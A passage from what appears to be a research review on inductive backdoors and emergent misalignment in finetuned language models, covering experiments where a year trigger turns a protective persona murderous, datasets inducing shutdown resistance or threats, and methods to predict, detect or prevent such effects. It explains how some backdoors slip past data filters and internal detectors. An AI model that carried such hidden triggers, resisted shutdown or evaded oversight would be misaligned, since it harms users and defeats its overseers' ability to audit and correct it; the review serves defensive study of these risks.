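L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The penalty acts like a stock of imaginary examples without the trait, a of them containing only the task and c only the trigger. The authors use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples it is about 76%. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, q is zero and they do nothing, which agrees with the finding that general instruction data had no effect in the bird-name experiment. The formula fails to explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data.

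This regression and the explanation by Betley and colleagues both use a penalty to choose between rules that fit equally well, but the penalty has opposite effects. It supposedly discourages GPT-4.1 from restricting the old names to questions about birds, but encourages the small models to do so. Both could be true if a larger model can represent the 19th century more readily, so that the broad persona incurs a smaller penalty. But then which rule is simpler depends on the model, so one can't tell from the data alone.

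The trigger in these experiments, unlike 1984, was in the training data. In a related experiment on answering in German, Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, and the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The Terminator data contained neither murder nor 1984, so the model could not have learned to link them from a contrast between clean and poisoned examples. At most, examples from different years might have taught the model that the year matters, and it would still have had to draw on its knowledge of the films for what happens in 1984.

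## Whether such effects can be predicted, detected or prevented

Betley and colleagues did not test their datasets in a realistic poisoning attack, such as slipping the examples into pretraining data or into one part of a company's post-training, and they tested no defenses. It was therefore unclear whether tools that screen training data would flag their datasets, whether methods for finding backdoors in trained models would find inductive ones, and whether changing the training could prevent the misalignment. Other groups have since studied prediction, detection and prevention, mostly for related effects.

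### Predicting side effects from the data

A fan of the films might have predicted the Terminator result, but most datasets don't involve a famous character. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Yaowen Ye and colleagues measured how well machine-learning researchers predict side effects when the data look ordinary. They used 64 datasets of about 150 examples, each built to induce one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if in the 19th century. Participants read examples from a dataset and chose which of the listed behaviors they expected it to induce. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, Ye and colleagues had 168 predictions from 21 researchers.

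The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chance was that high because many datasets induced several of the eight behaviors, and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behavior counted, the researchers scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for chance. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so a professional auditor with a full day might do better.

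GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correctly named a behavior that the dataset induced in 86% of trials. It named the intended behavior in only 57%, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown," which 67% of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time would therefore have scored 67%, more than the human experts did. The 57% is probably a better measure of the model's skill, and is still far above the experts' 21%. Nine months earlier, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) had reported that neither people nor frontier models could effectively predict unintended behaviors before training. The newer result is more encouraging, although it comes from different datasets.

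A list of eight options also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Ye and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, suggest four possible side effects for each dataset without seeing a list. For 19% of their full collection of 6,575 datasets, none of the four matched the intended behavior. The study could not have detected a case like the Terminator's, because it counted only behaviors that appeared in answers to a fixed set of test questions.

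Most of the side effects (72%) also appeared in all five other models that the group finetuned on the same data, which suggests that a good auditor could learn a lot from the data alone. But the share was 84% for datasets whose effect the AI auditors had predicted and 53% for those that all three auditors had missed. The effects that are hardest to foresee seem to depend more on the model. Some didn't reappear when the researchers finetuned the same model on the same dataset again.

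A developer could also extrapolate from behavior that is easy to measure. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on bad advice in one domain, such as medicine, while varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. They then measured the share of unsafe answers in that domain, p_in, and in another, such as do-it-yourself repairs, p_out. The two rates approximately followed

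Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, for instance, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 50% of repair questions, and a model at 50% on medicine would be at 31% on repairs.

Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the median R² (where 1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. There were clear exceptions. For one pair of domains, for example, the slope β was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four.

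This helps much less when the trigger is unknown. To fit α and β, someone must first measure p_out in at least a few models. For the Terminator backdoor, that would mean measuring it on prompts that give the year as 1984, and a developer who knew to test those would already have found the problem. The formula also describes how far a single trait spreads, whereas the Terminator model's goals reversed. Training that instilled the protector's goals more thoroughly might tie the model more firmly to the Terminator character, and so make it more murderous when told the year is 1984.

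### Detecting the data or the backdoor

Evans told Qureshi (2026) in the 80,000 Hours interview that a filter judging training examples one at a time could let through all the Hitler answers. It would presumably let through the protective Terminator goals too. An AI auditor that read the whole dataset would probably recognize the character. But auditing only part of the data can mislead, because clean examples elsewhere in the mixture can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found.

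Other methods look for the backdoor inside the finished model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to do this. At each layer, a language model represents its input as several thousand numbers, and each number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a much longer list, about 65,000 entries long for Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the entries are zero for any given input, and the network can approximately rebuild the original numbers from the rest. Each entry is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as text in Hebrew.

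The researchers ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same prompts, all containing the trigger, and calculated the average change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model),

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. They did this for three ordinary backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it behind a password, and the third made it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU." Five features were among the ten largest changes for at least two of the three.

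These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misclassify a text's sentiment by 96%, and that of a backdoor that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country by 79%. The approach worked less well for detecting triggered prompts. A classifier trained on features from the harmful-requests backdoor was tested on telling triggered prompts from clean ones for other backdoors. Its average score ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

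Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the five features on a version of the Israeli-dishes experiment with dates. Training examples dated 2027 were about Israeli food, while those dated 2024 to 2026 were about dishes from other countries. The finetuned Qwen3-8B favored Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features neither activated strongly nor reliably suppressed this bias. The only two features that consistently controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had found that finetuning their own Israeli-dishes model strengthened features related to Israel in general but not to Israeli food.

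Mahmoud and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor and conclude that such backdoors are narrow biases about a subject, unlike the broad change of mode they see in ordinary ones. But the trigger, 2027, was in the training data, and only the spread from food to politics came from generalization. The design is therefore closer to the second version of the Hitler experiment than to the Terminator experiment. The result shows that a detector built from ordinary backdoors can miss a behavior the model learned through generalization. It is only indirect evidence about the Terminator backdoor, where the change from protecting to killing looks more like a change of mode. The five features might or might not detect that change.

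Many backdoor detectors look for unusual internal activity, on the assumption that a backdoor adds something foreign to the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that such detectors may miss backdoors that work through a model's normal machinery. The Terminator backdoor probably works this way, because it relies on the model's ordinary knowledge of the films.

Most of these tools also need the trigger to be present. The features found by Mahmoud and colleagues indicate that a prompt is setting off a backdoor, which could be useful for monitoring a model in public use but won't help a tester discover that 1984 is the trigger. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activations in plain words. According to Qureshi, Evans thinks they may be able to detect an active malicious backdoor, but is less optimistic that they can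 find an inactive one or work out its trigger. The oracles also sometimes produce made-up explanations.

### Preventing the effect during training

Mixing good data into bad training data can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard test questions, at most 2.1% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training examples, 31.2% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. Finetuning on good data afterward worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time under the Python prompt and almost never without it.

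Neither remedy clearly applies to the Terminator model. Ordinary helpful examples contain no information about what the character does in 1984, and a developer who saw only protective goals in the data would have no reason to think a remedy was needed.

Betley and colleagues expected a different method, inoculation prompting, to help. The developer adds an instruction to every training example that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," and removes it after finetuning. The aim is for the model to show the trait less without the instruction than it would have after normal finetuning.

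It works, roughly, because training on the bad replies changes the weights less if an obedient assistant would already give those replies when instructed to. In the worked example for the Terminator, an instruction to play the character might raise the ordinary assistant's probability of giving each protective answer from 0.01 to 0.1. All three hypotheses would then fit the answers equally well, and the probability of the ordinary assistant would stay at its prior of 98%.

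The method has had some success outside small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic in which the method reduced emergent misalignment from cheating on coding tasks by 75–90%.

But Betley and colleagues say a developer must know which generalization to prevent, and they expect this to be difficult in practice. It is especially hard with the Terminator data, because the training replies are protective and an instruction to be malevolent would not account for them. The instruction would have to name or at least describe the character, which a developer could do only after understanding the danger.

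Dubiński and colleagues tested a vaguer instruction on the Hitler dataset with the hidden format. They trained ten GPT-4.1 models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In nine of them, this mostly suppressed the persona in tests without a system prompt, even though the questions used the format that normally triggers it. But when the instruction was restored, those nine models gave their name as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it.

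Other prompts also brought back the Hitler persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could produce it. A second inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every training run, and only very similar prompts revived it. It also describes the dataset much more accurately, which fits the warning that the developer needs to know what to prevent. However, Dubiński and colleagues caution against drawing a general rule from two prompts.

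In three experiments on Qwen models, Riché and colleagues also found that, after inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait appeared in response to prompts that did not ask for it. Some of these prompts negated the original instruction ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), while others only copied its sentence structure, shared a keyword with it or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting, which is meant to stop a trait from spreading, had therefore created new triggers for it, and a developer who tested the model without a system prompt could easily miss them.

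Their alternative replaces the instruction with a small set of additional weights. They first train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model and freeze it, train a second adapter on the actual task, and then keep only the second. The first adapter serves the same purpose as the inoculation prompt, but the training examples contain no special wording that could later act as a trigger.

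The basic version of the adapters added no surprising backdoors in the three experiments. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though the researchers call this weak evidence. The adapters also suppressed traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. On average across nine experiments, they balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one better than four other methods, including inoculation prompting, but the confidence intervals were wide. The basic version also lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants kept more of it, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and added some new backdoors.

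Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used inoculation prompts, which request the unwanted trait, on only part of the training data. They took the roughly 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These clean examples had varied prompts that did not request the unwanted trait, and the rest had the inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait then appeared less under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation, though still more than in a model trained entirely on clean data. It appeared more when the researchers put bad examples in the clean group by mistake.

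Both improvements still require a developer to know what the unwanted trait is, either to build an adapter for it or to pick out the examples that lack it. Every example in the Terminator data would appear to lack the trait.

One possible defense, which doesn't require naming a trait, is to restrict which layers of the network can change during training. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and used a slope, β, to measure how much the behavior spread to unsafe do-it-yourself advice. The slope was 0.37 when they trained only the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains they tested for unsafe advice, so a model could learn the narrow behavior well and spread it less. With sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the trait spread to other subjects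 nearly in full.
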